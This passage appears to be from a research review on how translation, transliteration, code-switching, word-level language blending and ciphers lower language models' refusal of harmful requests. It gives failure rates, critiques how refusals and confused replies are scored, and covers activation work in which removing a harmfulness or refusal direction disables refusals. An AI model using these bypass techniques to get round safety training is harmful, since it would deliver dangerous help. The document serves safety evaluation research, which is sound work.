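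A near-zero rate is harder to interpret. Safety training may have generalized, or, as with Base64, developers may have trained the model on the forms being tested. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, found that few laboratories report any multilingual safety training. But machine translation has made such training cheap, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that one guard model from the makers of Qwen already covers 119 languages. Qwen's low rate in Albanian could therefore come from a general ability to recognize harmful requests or from safety training in Albanian.

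### A small test on Llama 3.1

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested whether the language gap persists in an open model and whether anyone with a laptop could measure it. Gaikwad used a translation model to put 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard English-language benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small classifier then labelled the replies from Llama 3.1 8B as safe or unsafe. The whole test took about two hours on a laptop.

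Gaikwad dropped 25 copyright requests because they turned out to measure ability. The model would reproduce song lyrics in English but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. On the remaining 75 requests, Llama gave no unsafe answers in English. It gave between 5 and 8 in each of the other five languages, or 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in total. A Fisher exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, gave p = 0.0013.

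That test treats the 375 replies as independent, but they come from 75 requests asked five times each, so the p-value is somewhat too low. A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. In Swahili, 8 requests went from safe to unsafe and none went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all 8 going from safe to unsafe would be 1 in 256.

Requests that include a passage of background text made up a third of the 75 requests but led to 24 of the 35 unsafe answers. Longer prompts leave more room for translation errors and for the model to misread the text, so gaps in safety training may not fully explain the difference.

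Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof. It cannot separate the effect of safety training from the effects of translation errors, classifier mistakes, limited pretraining or cultural framing. As a partial check, Gaikwad kept only requests on which two translators roughly agreed, and this changed no language's rate by more than 2.4 percentage points. Gaikwad did no such check on the classifier, and no Yoruba speaker read the six replies that produced the 24% rate for Yoruba requests with background text.

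Gaikwad suggests that the drop from 79% in 2023 to 9.3% reflects two more years of multilingual safety training, but the comparison cannot show this because the models, requests and judges all differ. The 79% also includes every request that succeeded in at least one of several languages. And Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, less than a year after the GPT-4 test, so it could not have had two more years of training.

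### Changing the script, or only part of the request

Translation changes the words and often the alphabet. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tried to separate these effects. They wrote a harmless twin for each of 385 harmful requests, then changed both sets in four ways across 18 languages, from English and Spanish in the top tier for training data to Yoruba and Guaraní in the fourth. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse. The table shows some of the rates at which the models failed to refuse harmful requests.

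| Change | How they made it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard translation | Translate the whole request | Llama: about 8% on average in the top tier, 100% in Yoruba |
| Translationese | Translate, translate back to English, then translate again | Llama in Hindi: 48%, against 15% for standard translation |
| Transliteration | Translate, then respell by sound in another script | Llama: 99% in Korean, 97% in Chinese |
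| Code-switching | Translate only the words that make the request harmful | Llama: 82% with Yoruba, 85% with Zulu |

The transliteration results suggest that script affects refusals separately from language. Korean and Chinese have plenty of training text, and the models usually refused harmful requests in them. When the same requests were written in Latin letters, Llama refused almost none, which fits mismatched generalization.

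Ifebi and colleagues conclude that a language's script determines how vulnerable a model is to transliteration, because the effect reversed for several languages that already use Latin letters. But romanising Yoruba should change very little, since its alphabet is already Latin, and yet Qwen failed to refuse 75% of the requests in ordinary Yoruba and 0% in romanised Yoruba. Zeros like this may come from the conversion procedure rather than the models.

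Code-switching was effective in every tier, and the choice of language mattered less than it did for full translation. This may be because the surrounding English lets the model follow the gist of the request, while the words most likely to trigger a refusal are in another language.

All these rates are probably too high as measures of harmful help. Ifebi and colleagues counted any reply that was not a refusal as a successful attack. They removed replies that were very short, in the wrong language or full of invalid characters, but still counted fluent replies that misunderstood the question. The effect shows in Yoruba, where Gaikwad tested the same Llama model but counted only unsafe replies. Gaikwad found 7 in 75, while Ifebi and colleagues report a failure rate of 100%. The requests also differed, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

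Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* shows how much a model's measured safety depends on how confused replies are counted. When the researchers sent harmful requests in mixed languages to the company's Tiny Aya model, it refused 66% of them and gave confused replies to about 30%. The failure rate would be 4% if only unsafe replies counted as failures, but 34% if everything except refusals did.

### Which part of the request is in another language?

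Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, ran a more controlled test of code-switching. They used Chinese and Spanish, which all their models read well, so rarity could not explain the results. They divided each of 190 English requests into an instruction, such as "explain how to", and harmful content, such as "cut down a stop sign". They then made one version with only the instruction translated and another with only the content translated, and compared how often a model refused each version.

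The clearest effect was in Mistral Small 4, which refused 13.7 percentage points less often when the harmful content was in Spanish than when the instruction was in Spanish (95% interval 8.4 to 18.9). With a second judge model, the difference was 12.1 points. This is consistent with the idea that refusal depends partly on recognising harmful words in English. The result came from an exploratory addition to the study, but it remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

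For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, three of the four differences were about 5 points in the same direction and the fourth was close to zero. None was statistically significant after correction. GPT-5.4-mini showed no difference larger than 2 points. Which part of a request is in another language therefore seems to matter a good deal for some models and hardly at all for others.

Even this design doesn't isolate the harmful words completely. The harmful content is often longer than the instruction, so translating it also puts more of the prompt into another language. The results also provide little evidence about the most dangerous requests. Zhou and colleagues began with 300 requests and removed those that were hard to divide or that lost their meaning, which left only 3 of the 20 about chemical and biological harm.

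Mixing many languages has a larger effect but is less like ordinary speech. In *Multilingual Blending*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2024) translated each word of a request into a language picked at random from a small set, and told the model to reply in the same way. GPT-4o's failure rate was at most 6% in any single language, but it averaged more than 22% with mixtures and reached 40% with a blend of Thai, Danish, Hungarian and Arabic. Both the mixed request and the mixed reply contributed to the effect, much as with Base64 in 2023.

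*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) points out that speakers of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin routinely switch in and out of English. But people don't mix languages word by word at random, and text blended that way is closer to a cipher made of real words. It tests whether a model can follow meaning in an unfamiliar form, and reveals less about how safe the model is for bilingual users.

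### How a language differs from a cipher as a test

Languages differ in how much of the training data they make up. Song and colleagues sort them by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers train on. High-resource languages each make up more than 1% of it, medium-resource languages 0.1% to 1%, low-resource languages 0.01% to 0.1%, and extremely low-resource languages less than 0.01%. As a language's share falls, a model's ability to read and answer in it tends to decline, and so does the amount of safety data. Mismatched generalization should be worst where ability declines more slowly than safety. In the rarest languages, a model's ability may be too poor to produce a harmful answer of any use.

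*Minionese* suggests that the decline in safety may be abrupt. Llama mostly refused in 75% of the conditions involving second-tier languages such as Korean and Russian, but in only 31% of those involving third-tier languages such as Turkish and Swahili. But each tier has only four or five languages, so one or two unusual ones can make a gradual decline look abrupt. Swahili, for example, was unusually vulnerable in all three models.

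Unlike ciphers, languages also come with a culture. A translator's wording may be blunter, more formal or more innocent than the original. Yong, Ermis and colleagues emphasise that what counts as harmful varies from place to place. Tests translated from English can therefore miss local harms and the way local people would ask about them. Gaikwad lists slang, euphemism and religious or political references among the things translation tends to lose.

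One solution is to write requests directly in the language. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, did this for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. The benchmark has 14 requests per language, framed in culturally familiar ways such as a historical tale, a piece of folklore or a conversation with a traditional ruler. Faruna sent them to Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026, along with matching English requests, and summarised the loss of refusals as "refusal centroid drift":

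drift in language *L* = 1 − (refusal rate in *L*) / (refusal rate in English)

A drift of 0 means the model refuses as often as it does in English, and a drift of 1 means it never refuses. The published drift figures are simple differences between the two refusal rates, not results of this formula, so the table also gives the values the formula produces.

| Language | Refusal rate | Published drift | Drift by the formula |
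|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Yoruba | about 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Faruna argues that language is the main cause of the drop, and that the drop is larger in languages with less training text. The design cannot establish either point. The English requests were direct and blunt, while the others used stories and cultural settings, so the framing changed along with the language. The program that counted refusals looked mainly for English phrases such as "I can't", so it could record a polite refusal from Gemini in Igala as compliance. The ordering of the four languages is also uncertain, because with 14 requests the full gap between Yoruba and Igala is about three replies.

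The benchmark does document one harmful answer in each language to a request whose English counterpart Gemini refused, so some failures are real. But it doesn't include the same culturally framed requests in English, which would show how much of the effect comes from the framing. The loss of refusals may also depend on how natural the wording is. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that literal translations into four African languages sometimes conveyed the original intent more reliably than culturally adapted versions.

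The most important practical difference between these languages and ciphers is that people live their lives in the languages. A developer could have a model decline every message in Morse code and inconvenience almost nobody, but declining every message in Yoruba would cut off tens of millions of speakers. A safety measure for a natural language therefore has to let the model keep answering harmless requests, which current models do not always do. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) describes a model that refused unsafe requests at a largely stable rate across 12 languages, but refused 6.4% of safe requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other 11.

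Speakers of rare languages can also receive harmful content without trying to get around a model's safeguards. Yong, Menghini and Bach pointed out in 2023 that the risk extends beyond these speakers, because translation tools let attackers use languages they cannot speak. Google's translation service already covered 77 low-resource languages at the time.

Benchmarks typically cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with government bodies from Japan, Kenya, France and elsewhere, translated more than 6,000 prompts but also covered only ten languages.

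## Does the model fail to be safe, or fail to understand?

A model that cannot read a request is unlikely to answer it harmfully, so poor comprehension can look like good safety training. In some of the 2023 CipherChat tests, GPT-3.5 seemed safer than GPT-4, largely because about half of GPT-3.5's replies were garbled or irrelevant. The same problem affects recent results in African languages, where models refuse fewer harmful requests than they do in English but give harmful answers only slightly more often. A model can also look safe because it refuses anything written strangely. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to know whether the model can read the cipher, language or format, and how it responds to harmless requests written the same way.

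### Four possible outcomes

When a tester sends a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, one of four things can happen. Each produces a different pattern of results when the tester adds a matching harmless request and a comprehension check.

| What the model does | Reply to the harmful request | Reply to the harmless twin | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands and refuses | Refusal | Useful answer | Pass |
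| Understands and complies | Harmful answer | Useful answer | Pass |
| Misunderstands | Garbled or irrelevant text, or a complaint that it cannot read the request | Much the same | Fail |
| Refuses the form itself | Refusal | Refusal | Pass |

Simple scoring methods don't separate misunderstandings from safe or unsafe responses. Testers who count only harmful answers as failures score misunderstandings as safe, while those who count everything except refusals score them as failures. This is why the results for Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba conflict.

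Harmless twins show whether a model also refuses safe requests in an altered format, and a comprehension check shows whether it can read that format. Zhang and colleagues' tests of altered letters illustrate the difference. Mistral 7B refused almost everything in bold letters, just as Llama 3.1 8B did in look-alike letters, so the harmless twins alone could not distinguish the two models. But Llama could decode the look-alike letters, so it was refusing because of the format, while Mistral had not understood the requests because it could not decode the bold letters at all.

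Few researchers have paired harmful requests with harmless twins in this setting. Tests of over-refusal use ordinary text, and tests of encoded attacks use harmful requests, so neither covers harmless encoded requests. In 2023, Wei and colleagues sent one harmless prompt with each kind of attack, but they did so to check the model's ability, not whether it would refuse.

Mistakes in this kind of test also tend to make models look safer than they are. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that their AI judge scored a reply as a refusal when the model had only repeated the encoded text. Of the 12 measurement faults they list, six inflated apparent safety. Any reply that isn't harmful counts as safe by default, and researchers have little reason to look for errors when the result is reassuring.

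### Recalculating CipherChat

In CipherChat, Yuan and colleagues held whole conversations in cipher and concluded that more powerful models were less safe. They based this on the share of all replies that were unsafe. GPT-3.5 Turbo often failed to produce a sensible reply in cipher, which lowered its share of unsafe replies.

Their own data make a rough correction possible. Human annotators read 50 replies in each condition and called a reply valid if it was natural and relevant to the request. Refusals evidently counted as valid, since both models scored 100% on plain-text requests, to which neither gave an unsafe answer. The unsafe rate among valid replies is then:

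unsafe rate among valid replies = (unsafe replies / all replies) ÷ (valid replies / all replies)

The table applies this to the requests about crime. UTF and Unicode here are numeric codes for Chinese characters. The "no encoding" condition kept the role-play and unsafe examples but used ordinary language.

| Condition | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English, ASCII | 37.2% ÷ 0.48 = 78% | 68.3% ÷ 1.00 = 68% |
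| Chinese, UTF | 39.2% ÷ 0.52 = 75% | 46.2% ÷ 0.98 = 47% |
| Chinese, Unicode | 26.6% ÷ 0.72 = 37% | 10.7% ÷ 0.98 = 11% |
| English, no encoding | 38.2% ÷ 1.00 = 38% | 70.9% ÷ 0.96 = 74% |
| Chinese, no encoding | 35.7% ÷ 1.00 = 36% | 53.3% ÷ 1.00 = 53% |

In English ASCII and Chinese UTF, GPT-4 had the higher unsafe rate among all replies, but GPT-3.5 has the higher rate among valid ones. In Chinese Unicode, GPT-4 was already the safer model even when all replies were counted. Among valid replies, GPT-4 still has the higher unsafe rate only where there was no cipher to read. Comprehension can't explain the difference there, and GPT-4 may have followed the role-play and the unsafe examples more faithfully.

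The correction assumes that every unsafe reply was also valid. If the AI judge marked some garbled replies as unsafe, the corrected rates for GPT-3.5 are too high. Each validity figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 50 replies. GPT-3.5's true share of valid replies in ASCII could be anywhere from about 35% to 61%. Its corrected unsafe rate could therefore be as low as 60%, which is below GPT-4's, so sampling error could explain the reversal in ASCII. In UTF, the same calculation gives GPT-3.5 a corrected rate of at least 60%, compared with GPT-4's 47%, so that reversal is better supported.

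The two models' corrected rates may also describe different sets of requests, since GPT-3.5 may have given valid replies mainly to the shorter or simpler ones. Migone's bypass rates have the same problem, and more samples would not remove it.

The uncorrected rates are useful for judging risk, because GPT-4 did give harmful answers to more of the ASCII requests, but they are a poor guide to how far each model's safety training generalized. Two other models in the same study show this more clearly. In ASCII, Claude 2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had similar rates of unsafe replies, 0% and 2%, but 96% of Claude 2's replies were valid, compared with 6% of Llama 2's. In a sample of 50, that means none of Claude 2's 48 valid replies was unsafe, while one of Llama 2's three was.

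### Asking models only to decrypt

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, measured comprehension and refusal with the same task. They asked five models only to decrypt text. Decryption has one right answer, so scoring is simple. If a model decrypts harmless text well and harmful text badly, its ability to read the cipher probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

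The test used three kinds of text: harmless passages, harmful instructions, and harmful replies like those a jailbroken model might give. The table shows how often each model recovered the exact text from a Caesar cipher.

| Model | Harmless passages | Harmful instructions | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 64% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 76% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 30% | 51% |
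| Mistral Large | 8% | 5% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 2% | 3% |

Maskey and colleagues treat harmful instructions and harmful replies as tests of separate safety properties. Decrypting a harmful instruction does not carry it out, so they count Claude's drop from 99% to 64% as over-refusal. Decrypting a harmful reply puts harmful text on the screen, so they count GPT-4o's 95% as a failure to suppress unsafe output. However, the harmful replies were mostly short openings, so GPT-4o produced little that anyone could use.

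Not all of these drops are due to refusals. The study also used BLEU, a score that gives partial credit for matching sequences of words. On harmful instructions, GPT-4o's BLEU score fell only from 0.98 to 0.95, so it was still decrypting nearly everything, with small errors. Claude's fell from 1.00 to 0.65, almost exactly as its exact-match rate did, which is what would happen if it refused about a third of the instructions outright. The comparison is also imperfect because the harmless passages varied more in length and style than the harmful text.

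Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro could barely read the cipher even when the text was harmless, so refusals could hardly lower their scores on harmful text. Their scores were nearly the same for both kinds of text, which could be mistaken for a willingness to decrypt anything if the baseline were ignored.

A comprehension check has to use harmless text, preferably the harmless twins. If the researchers had tested Claude's comprehension only with harmful instructions, they would have concluded that it could read about two-thirds of the text, when it could read nearly all of it.

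The same four outcomes appeared when the study added safety filters to GPT-4o. With Llama Guard screening the encrypted input, GPT-4o still recovered 73% of the harmful instructions in the Caesar cipher. When Llama Guard screened the decrypted output, that fell to 7%, while performance on harmless text stayed at about 90%. Llama Guard could recognise the harmful content once it was in English, so it failed on the input because it couldn't understand the cipher. Another filter, which blocks text that looks statistically unlikely, was reacting to the form of the text, since it cut GPT-4o's success on Caesar text to 10% for harmless passages and 6% for harmful instructions.

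### Replies that neither help nor refuse

In rare languages, a large share of replies are neither harmful answers nor refusals. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls these replies "deflected", meaning that they miss the point of the request or show no sign that the model understood it. The study tested 16 models with harmful requests in English and in African languages, using human-corrected translations. The table shows how the replies changed from English to an average of six African languages.

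| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals | Deflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% → 38.1% | 56.3% → 17.8% | 3.8% → 44.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% → 32.6% | 81.0% → 43.4% | 5.0% → 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% → 2.4% | 76.0% → 53.6% | 21.9% → 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% → 7.5% | 80.7% → 79.9% | 8.4% → 12.6% |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8% → 17.2% | 78.1% → 62.7% | 6.1% → 20.1% |

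GPT-3.5 mostly replaced refusals with deflections, so counting only refusals would show a sharp drop, while counting only harmful answers would show no effect of language. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more than twice as many harmful answers, which poor comprehension cannot explain. Opus 4.8 behaved much the same in both settings.

A model can deflect a request it understands. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the requests in English, which it reads well, so it presumably avoided some of them on purpose. The labels are also unreliable, because the AI judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 65% of the African-language replies they checked. Still, Akinode and colleagues found independent evidence that comprehension is part of the problem. When they mixed English into the African-language requests, deflections fell, but harmful answers did not consistently rise.

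In the most extreme case, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues built HausaSafeLM, a set of 10,000 Hausa safety examples, and used it to train four versions of Qwen2.5 7B (*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, 2026). They sent 500 harmful requests to these four and to the original model, and used Gemini to judge the responses. All five models had a refusal rate of 100%.

The original model got a perfect score because it could barely write Hausa. The judge rated 96.2% of its replies as low quality. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model gave a muddled description of the shop and did not refuse. The judge had to label each reply either safe or unsafe, so harmless nonsense counted as safe. The study's "refusal rate" was therefore the share of harmless replies, and it was useless for comparing the models because the original model already had the maximum score.

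The quality scores did separate them. After supervised fine-tuning on all the data, 45% of the model's replies to harmful requests were of high or medium quality. Further training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one of two replies over the other, brought that share back down to about 5%. It also cut the rate at which the model wrongly refused harmless requests from 24.5% to 11%. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model when to refuse but makes it less fluent.

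The printed examples give reason to doubt this. In the two harmful cases shown in the paper, the DPO models rambled instead of refusing, much like the original model. The original model's false-refusal rate was similarly low, at 9.6%. DPO may have made the model worse at refusing anything in Hausa. The study covers one small model and one AI judge, so it provides little evidence about Hausa in stronger systems, but it clearly shows how the metric can fail.

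A model can become more likely to begin a harmful task while giving fewer harmful answers. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave models a tool for fetching web pages and sent them harmful requests that each named a page. Llama 3.2 3B fetched the page for 64% of the requests in English and 98% in Swahili. Once it had the page, it gave a harmful answer 40% of the time in English and 11% in Swahili. Overall, it gave harmful answers to roughly 26% of the requests in English and 11% in Swahili. It may have fetched many of the pages without understanding what the user wanted.

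Nawal and colleagues also audited the harmless replies from four small open models that were asked to answer English requests in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% of these replies were genuine refusals, while 51.5% were either excuses about language difficulties or failed attempts at an answer. Since the requests were in English, the models probably had more trouble writing than reading, as Llama did with the copyright requests that Gaikwad dropped.

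Not every safety failure in a rare language happens because the model failed to understand the request. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that average refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, while models often still answered harmless requests. That pattern points to a gap in safety training if the harmless answers made sense, so someone has to check them. In the Hausa study, the judge rated one model's answer to a question about a millet dish as helpful and high quality, although the answer was about human organisations.

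### Measuring comprehension by itself

A tester can also measure a model's ability in a form before sending any harmful requests. Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ConlangBench*, did this for 21 constructed (deliberately invented) languages, such as Esperanto and Klingon. They had 12 models translate sentences from each language into English and back. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a reference translation. They didn't test safety, but their results show how well each model translates each language, which a safety tester would need to know first.

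Reading and writing need separate scores because most models translated into English better than out of it. A model may therefore understand a harmful request in a constructed language but be unable to answer in it, which would make the model look safe. If the model is allowed to answer in English, its weak writing in the constructed language no longer hides whether it would have complied.

Ability also depends on where a language's words come from. Interlingua borrows its vocabulary from natural languages, so a model can often guess the meaning, whereas Klingon's vocabulary is invented. Copying an Interlingua sentence untranslated can even earn points, so Jeong and colleagues also calculated scores with those points subtracted. On these adjusted scores, the ten open models averaged 20.1 points when reading languages with borrowed words and only 4.5 when reading those with invented ones.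 For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the averages were 33.8 and 31.1. When asked to translate "A woman is reading" into Klingon, both matched the reference exactly, while some of the open models gave stock phrases such as a greeting. A safety test in Klingon could therefore be informative for GPT-5.5, but for most of the open models it would mainly measure their failure to understand the language.

Training can improve a model's understanding of an unfamiliar form. Qwen3.5 9B's reading score rose from 9.7 to 55.4 after it trained on about a million tokens of Klingon translation. A tester could teach a model a form using data that contains no refusals, confirm that the model has learned it, and then test its safety in that form.

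Translating a request into some languages or formats loses meaning, however good the reader is. Toki Pona has only about 130 words, so its speakers describe a hovercraft as a house that moves on water. Models usually score higher at reading a language than at writing it, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 52.1 when writing Toki Pona and 34.5 when reading it, because its sentences are ambiguous. If a model answered a harmful request in Toki Pona, the translation might have lost the harmful meaning.

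Translation scores are a limited check on comprehension, because chrF++ compares spelling rather than meaning, and an average over ordinary sentences does not show whether a model understood a particular request. A tester can check comprehension more directly by testing it on each request and keeping only those the model understood, but this can bias the comparison between languages. Suppose a model understands 90 of 100 requests in English and 40 in Igbo. The 40 may be shorter or more bluntly worded, so comparing refusal rates on the two sets would mix the effect of language with differences between the two sets of requests.

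Zhou and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they used an automatic check to discard translations that had lost their meaning. The number of requests it rejected varied with the combination of languages, so they could not assume that the rejections were independent of the translation they were studying. Comparing the same 40 requests in both languages removes the mismatch, but the result then applies only to requests that are easy for the model to read.

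## What happens inside the model when the form changes?

When a model answers a harmful request in a rare language, its activations often still show that the request resembles other harmful ones, but this doesn't lead to a refusal. The evidence for ciphers is weaker. Any such signal seems to appear too late in the model's processing to trigger a refusal, and small models may not understand the text. Researchers disagree about how far either account holds, partly because they use similar names for different measurements. They also need access to a model's activations, so they have mostly studied open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

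### How to compute a harmfulness direction

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers called an activation. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the list. Researchers usually examine the activation of the prompt's last token, because by then the model has processed the whole request and is about to reply.

A harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activation for harmful prompts and the average for harmless ones. Aziz, Hanif and Koto, in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, define it at a given layer as:

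*v* = (*μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)) / ‖*μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)‖

Each *μ* is an average activation, and the double bars stand for length, so *v* has length 1. To project a prompt *x* onto this direction, the researcher multiplies its activation *h*(*x*) by *v*, number by number, and adds up the results. The total is the prompt's harmfulness score, *s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*.

Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands. If harmful prompts average (5, 3) and harmless ones (1, 0), the difference is (4, 3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.8, 0.6). A new prompt at (4, 2) scores 4.4 and one at (1, 1) scores 1.4, so the first looks more like the harmful examples.

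Researchers can also change the activation and see whether the model's behavior changes too. They remove the direction by subtracting *s*(*x*) × *v*, or strengthen it by adding a multiple of *v*. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that removing the direction effectively stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

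Much of the later confusion comes from the name "refusal direction". In English, a safety-trained model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between its average activations on the two sets mixes its recognition of harm with its preparation to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgment of whether the request was harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, so even speaking of a single refusal direction is a simplification.

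If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, safety training can fail at either one when the form of a request changes. Ifebi and colleagues call a failure upstream when the model doesn't detect the harm, and downstream when it detects the harm but doesn't refuse, and they allow for mixed cases. These failures need different remedies even though the replies look the same. A model that already recognises harm in Khmer, for example, may need only a better connection between that recognition and its refusals.

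### A cipher and the start of a refusal

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the attention heads that turn recognition of a sensitive prompt into refusal. Attention heads are small units in each layer that move information between tokens. Frank paired each sensitive prompt with a control of the same structure, such as a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 with one about the Berlin Wall in 1989. Swapping one head's activation between the two prompts shows how much that head affects refusal.

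In Qwen3-8B, the strongest candidate for starting a refusal was an attention head in layer 17. It contributed less than 1% of the direct push toward a refusal, but when Frank disabled it, five of six later heads contributed less. Frank calls the early head a gate and the later ones amplifiers. Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B have a similar arrangement, with the gate in layer 13.

Frank then taught each model a substitution cipher through examples in the prompt and sent 120 enciphered requests. The table shows the average detection score, which is a projection onto the difference between sensitive and control prompts.

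| Model | Requests | Gate layer | Layer measured | Plain text | Cipher | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Politically sensitive in China | 17 | 35 | 142.3 | 48.5 | 65.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | Harmful | 13 | 16 | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Harmful | 13 | 14 | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70% |

The percentages don't measure how much recognition survived, because the score has no natural zero. In Qwen, harmless controls average 110.5. The sensitive prompts scored about 32 points above that average in plain text and 62 points below it in cipher. The enciphered prompts therefore kept about a third of their plain-text score, but by this measure nothing marked them as sensitive.

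All three scores also come from layers after the gate. The swapping test is more informative about the gate itself. By one of Frank's two measures, swapping the gate's activation had about 99% less effect in cipher than in plain text in Phi and Gemma, and 70% less in Qwen.

Phi's results suggest late recognition. At the gate, its enciphered harmful prompts scored about the same as harmless ones, but they scored higher in layers 24 to 29. Each layer passes its output only to later layers, so while the model is processing a given token, layer 24 cannot affect a gate in layer 13. If those late layers register what the request means, Phi recognises the harm only after the point where a refusal would normally begin.

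Frank also took the gate's activation from the plain-text version of each request and inserted it while Phi was processing the cipher. An automatic check then counted 58 refusals in 120 requests, up from none. This shows that the rest of the refusal machinery can still work on enciphered text, but not that Phi had recognised anything in the cipher, because the inserted activation already contained the recognition from the plain-text version. The same test produced no refusals in Qwen, but by the same check Qwen had refused only 9 of the 120 requests in plain text, so there was little to restore.

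Frank cautions that the late signal could reflect the decoded meaning of the request or merely activity that goes with solving a cipher, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. The models mostly decoded the text or treated it as a puzzle rather than giving harmful answers. The gate is also only part of the mechanism, so its inactivity alone can't explain why refusals disappeared in cipher. When Frank disabled it in plain text, Phi still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests, whereas disabling ten heads across several layers cut that to 8.

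The simplest alternative is that these models could not read the cipher. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. It used five ciphers to test classifiers that look for harmful content in Llama 3.1's activations. The classifiers were scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC rose from about 0.60 before the model had learned the ciphers to 0.99 after further training taught it to decode them. The harm signal in ciphered text appears to depend on whether the model understands the text, and the models Frank tested are no larger than Llama.

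### Harm that the model registers and does not act on

Languages allow a better test, because small models can read at least some of the prompts they fail to refuse. Aziz and colleagues tested three models on the same prompts translated into 23 languages and found the drop in average refusals described earlier, from 87.9% to 43.9%. Results differed a good deal between the models.

| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
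|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |

Aziz and colleagues computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages. Removing it cut refusals of harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction does affect refusals. They then used it to score prompts in the other 13 languages, which they had not used to compute it. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of these languages and far above chance even in the worst. They conclude that a complete lack of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

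Their explanation is that the scores shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses when the score passes 6, and harmful prompts in English score about 10 and harmless ones about 2. If the scores in Khmer are about 5 and −3, the two groups are just as far apart, but the harmful prompts score too low to trigger a refusal. In all three models, harmful prompts in low-resource languages did score lower on average.

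Adding the direction back restored many refusals, though it had to be added more strongly for prompts in rarer languages. This alone is weak evidence that the model recognizes harmful prompts, because adding the direction also makes a model refuse harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues got stronger evidence from a more selective version of the experiment. They trained a small classifier on the model's activations, including 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. They added the direction only when the classifier flagged a prompt as harmful, and removed it otherwise. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from about 10% to 12.7%. This could not happen if harmful and harmless prompts produced indistinguishable activations.

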